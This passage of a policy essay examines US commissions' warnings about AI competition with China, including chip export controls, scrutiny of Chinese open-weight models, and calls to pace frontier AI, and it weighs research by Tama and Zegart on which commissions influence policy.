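Private companies provided the large-scale spending instead. Luong cites Bloomberg Intelligence estimates that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google spent at least $350 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 and would spend more than $400 billion in 2026. The AI commission's proposals totaled just over $170 billion over several years. Even if Congress had followed the commission's plan exactly, the plan's research budget for 2026 would have been $32 billion, less than a tenth of what the four companies were expected to spend that year.

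China's main cloud companies spent less than $40 billion in 2025 by the same estimates. Bank of America had put Chinese spending at up to $98 billion, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but American companies were spending several times as much on either figure.

The companies were building data centers because they expected customers. Some of their executives cited competition with China when they asked for faster permits or lighter regulation, but the commissions' reports probably caused little of the spending. Private spending also weakened the USCC's case for a state project, since investors were funding AI faster than Congress could have.

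### From building AGI to guarding chips and models

By November 2025 Helberg and Cleveland had left the USCC, and Reva Price chaired it. Michael Kuiken, who had proposed the Manhattan Project for AI, was still a member and became vice chair in 2026. All twelve members approved the USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025), which made 28 recommendations. An AGI program was not among the ten they listed as most important.

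The members may not have dropped the idea, since one of the ten, on competition with China in advanced technology, appeared only in a classified annex. But if the country needed a Manhattan Project, it is odd that they stopped saying so in public after a single year.

The USCC's members did use similar reasoning about quantum computers, which could one day break the codes that protect banking and government secrets. The USCC asked Congress to adopt a "Quantum First" goal for 2030. For this recommendation, its members presumed that China was racing to build a code-breaking machine and was "likely concealing" its best work. When secrecy is presumed, missing evidence can be counted as a sign of the threat, as it was with the submarine detector that worried Team B. The members at least said openly that they were presuming this. The goal is also easier to defend than the AGI program, because governments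 can switch to new codes, and that is worth doing whoever builds the machine first.

In 2025, American companies could still sell some advanced chips to China with a license. The USCC's main proposal on AI that year was for Congress to replace these sales with rentals, so that Chinese customers could use chips above a certain level of performance only through the cloud. Providers would have to check who their customers were and report anything suspicious. They could also cut off a customer who turned out to be working for the army, which a seller can't do once a chip is sold.

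The government moved in the opposite direction within weeks. In December 2025 it approved exports of Nvidia's second most advanced chip to China, The News reported. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed data center chips there in one quarter of 2026 before it stopped shipping them, according to Stan.

Renting also left a loophole. In its 2026 report, published on November 18, the USCC found that Chinese companies were using Nvidia chips remotely in data centers in places such as Malaysia. The same week, the Commerce Department issued rules to close the loophole. The finding is consistent with the USCC's 2025 plan, which called for supervised rentals, because these rentals were unsupervised. But it suggests that the plan depended heavily on providers knowing who their customers really were.

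The 2026 report had 30 recommendations, and Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) describes two that bear on AI. Under the first, exporters of advanced AI chips to China would have to certify that the sale did not use up manufacturing capacity that American customers needed. This would cover advanced wafers, the fast memory that AI chips need and the packaging that joins the parts together. The argument is now that if factories can make only so many chips, each one sold to a Chinese company is one that an American company can't buy. It no longer depends on what China would do with the chips.

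The second recommendation covered the use of Chinese open-weight models in the United States. Independent experts would have to assess such a model's security before anyone could use it in critical infrastructure, national security work or a system that holds sensitive personal data, and permission would expire after a set time. Companies would also have to disclose more about where their models came from.

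Over two years the USCC went from asking the government to help build the most powerful AI to asking it to control who gets American chips and who uses Chinese models. The newer requests are smaller, and an agency could carry them out. They also rest on claims that are easier to check, such as claims about where a data center is or which model a company runs.

### Chinese models in American companies

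Two days later, two Republican committee chairmen, John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China and Andrew Garbarino of the Homeland Security Committee, issued a much more alarming report on the same models. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) dates the investigation to April 2026, when the chairmen began writing to American companies. All the investigation's leaders were serving lawmakers from one party, so it was not an advisory commission. They were more open to charges of partisanship than the USCC, but they could write legislation themselves.

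They had good evidence that American companies use Chinese models. Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, gave them documents and briefings. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reported that the companies used the models for customer service, coding and taking inventory. Companies use Chinese models mostly because they cost less. According to Luong, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on one index in January 2026 and cost about a quarter as much.

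The chairmen compared the models to telephone equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. The House intelligence committee warned about Huawei in 2012, but small carriers kept buying from it, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove the equipment. In their foreword, published by the House Homeland Security Committee, the chairmen argued that an AI model would be harder to trace because anyone can copy, alter and rename it. That is true, but they also wrote that replacing a model can take months of work, much less than the years it took to replace Huawei's equipment. A company can also run a downloaded model entirely on its own computers, so the maker has no automatic way to monitor it or switch it off. Hidden flaws are a more serious worry, and an independent review might find some of them.

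The chairmen's boldest claim was that nobody could still assume Chinese models were safely six months behind, especially in hacking. Their main example was a model from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai. In September 2026 an American developer reported that the model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. A five-month lag is hardly different from six, but anyone could now download a model with abilities that an American company had held back, and could remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars.

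Their evidence of Chinese intentions was mixed. The State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", which is official policy. But the claim that Beijing wants foreign customers to become dependent rests partly on researchers at a state academy, who described combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". A scholar at a state institution may be describing policy, proposing it or trying to impress the people who make it. Pipes had the same problem when he drew conclusions about Soviet leaders from articles by Soviet officers.

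The chairmen wanted to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to support American open-weight models that could compete with them on price. Supporting American models would be useful even if the threat proved smaller than the chairmen thought, because American companies chose the Chinese models for being cheap and good.

### Calls to slow down

While these panels worried that the United States might lose its lead, many people building American AI had begun asking for a slower pace. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the government to back an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September, with support from the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. That month ABC News' *As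 the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) described officials in both the United States and China as worried about the risks, even as China closed the gap.

In mid-September, President Trump called fears that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax". On October 4 he announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", under the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. A task force can coordinate agencies, but only Congress could fund a project like the one the USCC proposed in 2024.

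In November Amodei set out a plan for the leading companies in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2". It included outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that an industry writes for its own benefit. His suspicion is reasonable, since Amodei's company, Anthropic, was one of the leaders and rules often hurt smaller rivals more.

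Each wait would shorten the American lead by two or three months. The country could wait once and still be well ahead if its lead is eight months, but if the lead is four months, one wait would use up most of it and a second might end it.

That arithmetic assumes that Chinese companies would keep their pace while the Americans waited. The House chairmen concluded that much of China's apparent progress came from capabilities its developers had extracted from American models. If so, pausing the release of stronger American models would slow the Chinese too, because they would have less to copy. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's own research suggest that Chinese companies could make a good deal of progress without copying. Nobody has measured how much, which a government would need to know when deciding whether to slow down.

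## Which features made commissions' warnings stick

Congress never funded the AGI program that the USCC asked for in 2024, but it wrote a good number of the AI commission's first proposals into law within a year of receiving them. Most people in Washington would have expected the inaction and been surprised by the laws. Lloyd Cutler, who was White House counsel to two presidents, used to joke that a new president should blame his predecessor in the first crisis, appoint a commission in the second, and prepare to leave office in the third.

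In *Terrorism and National Security Reform*, Tama retells the joke as an example of the view he wanted to test. He asked whether commissions bring about reforms that would not otherwise happen, and why some have much more influence than others.

### Fifty-one panels

Jordan Tama, a political scientist at American University, counted a panel as a commission only if it was temporary and had at least two members, one or more of them from outside government. Congress or the executive branch must create it, it can only advise, and it must report within four years. This definition excludes the base-closure commissions, whose lists had more than advisory force, and the ad hoc groups of standing bodies such as the Defense Science Board, which produced the 1980s studies of computing and chips.

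Tama (2011), in *The Impact of National Security Commissions*, found 51 national security panels that reported between 1981, when Reagan took office, and the end of 2006. In the roundtable by Holsti and colleagues, one contributor starts the period in 1961 and another in 1983, but the chapter with the statistics gives 1981. *U.S. National Security Commissions, 1981-2009* (Tama, 2013) later extended the data to January 2009.

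Tama measured a panel's influence partly by checking whether the government had adopted its main proposals, at least in part, within two years. He also interviewed 209 commissioners, staff members and officials, and asked them to rate a panel's effect on policy from one (none) to five (very large). Panels' scores ranged from 1.33 for a 1992 commission on assigning women in the armed forces to 4.61 for the commission on the September 11 attacks, with a median of 2.95.

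A crisis, which Tama defined as a disaster or a government scandal, mattered most. Panels that officials appointed after a crisis led to more reform than panels they appointed in quiet times to promote a policy, even though the usual motive after a disaster is to deflect blame. Tama argues that a crisis makes existing arrangements unpopular and leaves politicians looking for a plan, and that the easiest plan to adopt is one that respected people from both parties have just agreed on.

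Executive branch panels had more influence than congressional ones. They start sooner and their members are usually less divided, so they can report before the pressure fades. Panels with a narrow mandate also did better, because their members find it easier to agree and to campaign for the result. *Recipe for Success* (2025), a memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, gives the adoption rates from his study. Panels that the executive branch created in response to a crisis had about half of their recommendations carried out, on average. Panels without a crisis had about 31% fully adopted.

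In February 2004, after inspectors had found no banned weapons in Iraq, President George W. Bush appointed a panel under former senator Charles Robb and Judge Laurence Silberman, mainly to protect his reelection campaign. The panel made 74 proposals in March 2005, including one to combine the FBI's intelligence, counterintelligence and counterterrorism divisions into a single service. Robert Mueller, the FBI's director, opposed it. Bush's homeland security adviser kept pressing the agencies, and Bush overruled the objections. Officials told Tama that the White House had not considered such a change before the report, and a senior FBI official agreed that the commission was the reason for it. Because the FBI had resisted the change, that official's testimony is better evidence of influence than a count of laws. The case also fits a point Tama made later in *Crises, Commissions, and Reform*,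 that presidents can use commissions to assert power over their own agencies.

### Doubts about the scores

The September 11 commission, the top-scoring panel, doesn't fit the pattern well, because Congress created it and its mandate was broad. Tama argues that a panel's conduct also matters, and this one reported unanimously and lobbied hard.

Loch Johnson, one of the reviewers, raised a more awkward objection. Tama had as few as two interviews for some panels, and the median was six. The Aspin-Brown Commission on intelligence scored 2.78, while Paul Bremer's National Commission on Terrorism, which reported in 2000, scored 3.08. Yet the government adopted none of the Bremer panel's main proposals in the next year and a half. Johnson was not neutral, because he had worked for Les Aspin on the lower-scoring commission, but his example does show that a panel's score can disagree with its record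 of adopted proposals. Tama's interviews took place after the September 11 attacks, and some interviewees may have given the Bremer panel credit for having worried about terrorism.

The executive branch's advantage may also reflect the circumstances in which panels are created. Officials who appoint a panel sometimes already want what it will recommend. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defense secretary, opposed keeping American troops in Lebanon, and he sponsored the commission whose report on the 1983 bombing of the Marine barracks in Beirut strengthened his position. Congress is more likely to create a panel when it is deadlocked. In Wilson Quarterly's *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels* (2011), Tama counts 29 of the 45 national security panels since 1993 as creations of Congress, many of them the work of frustrated centrists. If Congress gives its panels harder problems, they will get less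 done however good they are.

### The ignored proposals of the 1990s

Amy Zegart, another political scientist, found much less influence. Zegart (2007), in *Spying Blind*, followed up twelve unclassified studies of intelligence and counterterrorism from the decade before September 11, 2001. They made 514 recommendations, of which 340 concerned the CIA, the FBI and the other intelligence agencies. By the day of the attacks, this had happened to the 340:

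| Result | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fully carried out | 35 | 10% |
| Partly carried out | 30 | 9% |
| Carried out to an unknown extent | 7 | 2% |
| No action | 268 | 79% |

Some of the 35 successes only asked for further study.

This record is poor, but only six of the twelve studies came from blue-ribbon panels. Three came from think tanks and three from inside the government, including the FBI's own strategic plan, which supplied 54 of the 340 recommendations. An agency's failure to follow its own plan has little to do with how well outsiders can persuade.

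Zegart and Tama also define success differently. Zegart credits a commission only when agencies carry out its proposal, while Tama does so when the government adopts it, since most commissions have closed by the time anyone carries out their ideas. She stops counting on September 11, and he gives each panel two years. The Hart-Rudman commission's plan for a homeland security agency is therefore ignored by her count and a success by his. Both results fit the idea that panels get little done until there is a disaster.

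Zegart thinks the ignored panels were right. In the blog post *9/11*, which defends the book against the charge of hindsight, Zegart (2007) wrote that 84% of the proposals dealt with four problems, including poor sharing of information and too few good human sources. The inquiries after the attacks found the same weaknesses, but they are not fully independent confirmation because they drew partly on the same ideas. Glenn Hastedt, another reviewer of Tama's book, traces the proposal for a director of national intelligence back to at least 1971. Lee Hamilton, the September 11 commission's vice chair, had publicly endorsed it before the commission began.

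Other scholars doubt that the agencies needed the reforms. *How Intelligent Is Intelligence Reform?*, a reply to an article by Zegart, argues that she assumed new threats required reorganization and preferred centralization regardless of circumstances. It also argues that the agencies had given accurate strategic warning of the terrorist threat. If that's right, ignoring most of the 340 proposals did little harm.

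### Two commissions from one law

The same defense act that created the AI commission in 2018 also created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission to recommend a strategy for defending the country against cyberattacks. Its name comes from a 1953 exercise in which President Eisenhower had competing teams argue for different policies toward the Soviet Union. Judging by Tama's results, neither commission should have achieved much, because Congress had created both, their subjects were broad, and no disaster had prompted either.

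The AI commission had no serving legislators, while the Solarium commission had four, along with four officials from the executive branch and six people from outside government. Its co-chairs were Senator Angus King, who sat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, and Representative Mike Gallagher. Another member, Jim Langevin, chaired a subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee. The executive director, Mark Montgomery, had been the Senate committee's policy director.

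The staff interviewed more than 300 people and held over 160 meetings with industry. They also copied the 1953 exercise, with teams testing competing strategies against imaginary cyberattacks while commissioners and other experts judged the results. Because officials sat on the panel, their agencies had seen its ideas before the finished report came out. One adviser said the officials had good reason to take part, because Congress might otherwise pass laws they disliked.

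The report came out in March 2020 with 82 recommendations, 54 of which the staff had already turned into more than 250 pages of draft bills. Then the pandemic shut offices and disrupted lobbying. Montgomery thought the commission's proposals became some of the easiest for legislators to obtain when they needed material for the annual defense act. FDD counts 22 of the commission's provisions in the act for 2021, while the commission itself counted 25 recommendations.

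The AI commission got about 19 recommendations into the same act, though none of its members were legislators. These counts are rough, but a gap of three to six is too small to credit much to having legislators as members. Both commissions supplied finished text and had close ties to the committees that write the defense act, which probably mattered more.

A panel can also fail because its members include serving legislators. Twelve of the 18 members of President Obama's 2010 commission on the federal debt were in Congress, and only 11 of the 18 supported its final proposals. Tama thought the split was predictable, because the legislators faced the same party pressures as their colleagues in Congress. The parties had no settled positions on cybersecurity, which the Solarium staff regarded as one of their main advantages.

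### Who grades the work

FDD's memo says that Congress and the executive branch carried out 58% of the Solarium proposals in full or in part within two years. It presents this as a high level of success for a panel without a crisis, right after giving Tama's figure of 31% for such panels. But Tama's figure refers to full adoption. Edwards (2022), in *Cyberspace Solarium Commission Report*, reported that 25 of the 82 proposals (30.5%) were fully implemented, so by that standard the commission did about as well as the average panel without a crisis. Even this comparison may favor the Solarium commission, because Tama looked at panels' main proposals, while the 82 include many small ones.

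The grades come from CSC 2.0, a successor organization that FDD hosts and Montgomery runs. Every year it sorts the proposals into five groups, from "implemented" to those facing significant barriers. People grading their own proposals will be tempted to mark generously, and the published figures are not always consistent. FDD's memo of October 2025 claimed that three-quarters of the recommendations had been implemented after five years. Less than two weeks later, the *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma, 2025) put the share fully implemented at about 35%, with another 34% "nearing implementation", for a total of 69%.

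The graders' publication of bad news counts in their favor, but it isn't proof of neutrality, because bad news also suits an organization that wants Congress to do more. The fully implemented share was 48% in 2024, when *2024 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma and Montgomery, 2024) reported good progress on about 80% of the list. CyberScoop noted that the 2025 report was the first of five to find the country going backward. That report urged the Trump administration to reverse its cuts to cybersecurity staff and budgets. Nearly a quarter of the finished proposals had lost that status, which neither Tama's two-year measure nor a count of provisions in a defense act would have caught, since an office that Congress creates can lose its staff a few years later.

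### Six features in eight cases

Tama's results explain which panels governments listen to, but not whether those panels were right about a foreign rival. The historical cases help a little with that question. The table below lists six features of each panel, the uptake of its advice, and the later verdict on its threat claim. The entries are rough judgments, and "none known" means only that no dissent is on record.

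| Panel | Secrets about the rival | Dissent | Focusing event | Drafted law | Lasting advocates | Industry that would gain | Uptake | Threat claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb advisers, 1941 | Almost none | None known | Pearl Harbor | No | Vannevar Bush | Little | High | Wrong about Germany |
| Gaither panel, 1957 | Some | None known | Sputnik | No | Nitze | Defense | Partial | Wrong on missiles |
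| Team B, 1976 | Full | None known | Afghanistan, three years later | No | Committee on the Present Danger | Defense | Indirect | Mostly wrong |
| Chip task force, 1987 | Little needed | None known | None | No | Chipmakers | Chips | Partial | Unresolved |
| Rumsfeld Commission, 1998 | Full | None | North Korean launch | No | Republicans in Congress | Missile defense | High | Too early |
| Hart-Rudman commission, 2001 | Unclear | None known | September 11 | No | Co-chairs, Senator Lieberman | Little | High after the attacks | Right |
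| AI commission, 2021 | Some | None | None | Yes | SCSP | Computing, chips | Partial | Open until 2031 |
| USCC on AGI, 2024 | Some | None | DeepSeek's R1, arguably | No | Few | AI companies | None | Unsupported |

A focusing event best predicts uptake, as Tama would expect. All three panels with high uptake had a shock within a year of reporting. The Gaither panel also had a shock, Sputnik, but got only part of what it wanted because the president didn't want to spend the money.

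However, this test depends on judging which events count. DeepSeek's R1 alarmed Washington two months after the USCC's report, and Congress still didn't fund a project. R1 could be a real focusing event that failed to move Congress, or it could be too small to count. Knowing the outcome makes the second reading tempting, but if every event that fails to produce action is dismissed as too small, no case can disprove the rule.

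The next feature is having advocates who keep pressing for a commission's recommendations. Tama's interviews support this. Harold Brown, who led the Aspin-Brown Commission after Aspin, admitted that "We didn't make a big push". Members of the September 11 commission kept campaigning with private money after it closed, and issued report cards on the government's progress. Persistence matters more than a memorable slogan. The USCC had a single big recommendation in 2024 and it made no progress, although William Webster, a former head of both the FBI and the CIA, thought one commission had failed because it lacked one.

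In six of the eight rows, an industry stood to gain, and those cases cover every level of uptake from none to high. The bomb advisers and the Hart-Rudman commission succeeded without much commercial interest behind them. Business support probably has more effect on which remedy passes than on whether a warning is heard. Chipmakers got their research consortium, while the Hart-Rudman commission's proposals for science teaching, which had no comparable lobby, fell short.

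Drafted law is too rare in these cases to test, since only the AI commission supplied it.

### Features that go with being right

None of the six features separates the accurate threat claims from the others.

Team B and the Rumsfeld Commission had the fullest access to secrets of any panel in the table, and both were wrong on important points. Their errors were mostly about what a rival would do next, and secret files held little on that, though they are good evidence of what a rival has already built. Access did make both panels harder to contradict, because most critics couldn't see the same material.

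Agreement among a commission's members is stronger evidence when they reach their views independently. Suppose nine experts each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and they answer independently. If all nine give the same answer, the odds that it is correct are (0.6/0.4)⁹, or about 38 to 1. But if they will sign whatever the group settles on, because they know that a split report has less influence, their nine signatures are no better evidence than one person's opinion, and the odds are 3 to 2.

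More than two-thirds of the panels in Tama's study were unanimous, and he points out that members gain little by dissenting. Samantha Ravich, a Solarium commissioner, described weighing whether a divisive issue was worth a published minority view. A unanimous report may therefore omit whatever its members couldn't agree on. Frederick Brooks disagreed with the majority in the Defense Science Board's computing study, the one 1980s study with open dissent, and made the better forecast.

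A focusing event can make a mistaken warning seem correct. Neither Sputnik nor the North Korean launch showed how many missiles the rival would build or when. Of the shocks in the table that helped a panel, only the September 11 attacks confirmed that panel's main claim about the danger.

Having a persistent advocate is not a reliable sign that a commission's warning was accurate. Paul Nitze was one of the most effective advocates, but both panels he worked for, the Gaither panel and Team B, overestimated the Soviet missile threat.

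A commercial stake is a reason to suspect a commission's warning, but the record only weakly supports that suspicion. The Hart-Rudman commission had little industry interest behind it and was right. The bomb advisers also had little industry interest behind them, and they were right that a bomb would work but wrong about Germany.

Panels tended to be accurate when they described their own government, as the Gaither panel did on bombers and the AI commission did on the Pentagon. If Zegart is correct, the ignored intelligence panels she describes were accurate too. But agencies didn't always act on accurate warnings. The Air Force dispersed its bombers, while the intelligence agencies left most of their problems alone until 2001.

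Tama's explanation of influence gives a reason to expect this gap. He argues that commissions persuade through political credibility, meaning independence, well-known members and support from both parties, and that specialized knowledge usually counts for less. Legislators can infer from that credibility that it is safe to vote for a proposal, but they learn very little from it about Soviet factories or Chinese laboratories. The bomb advisers are the main exception, because a calculation changed James Conant's mind.

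### Too few cases, and the famous ones

Eight panels are too few to show with much confidence which features mattered. Six features, each present or absent, can combine in 64 ways, so most combinations never occur in the table. Some features also occurred together. The Rumsfeld Commission had full access, a narrow question, a unanimous report, a missile launch six weeks later and a friendly majority in Congress. Any one of these could have been decisive, and no other panel in the table differs from the commission in just one respect.

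Tama's sample of 51 panels is large enough for statistical tests, but only two of the eight, the Rumsfeld and Hart-Rudman commissions, fall within his period and definition. The others came too early or too late, or belonged to standing bodies. His results may still apply to them, since there is no obvious reason why a crisis should have mattered less in 1957, but this is an extrapolation. The AI commission has already done better than his results would suggest for a congressional panel with a broad mandate and no crisis.

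The comparison is also distorted by fame, because people remember a commission when a law, a scandal or a disaster followed it. Suppose 40 panels draft their own bills and ten of them succeed. If historians remember all ten successes and only two of the failures, drafting bills will seem to work 83% of the time, when the true rate is 25%. Tama avoided most of this problem by collecting every panel in his field. The table does not avoid it, and it also affects the judgments about accuracy. The missile gap is famous because the claim was so wrong, while a correct warning may be forgotten if the government quietly fixes the problem and the rival gives up.

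A fuller test would score all of Tama's panels on their threat claims as well as their influence, though many claims could not be scored because they had no date or the important part is still secret.
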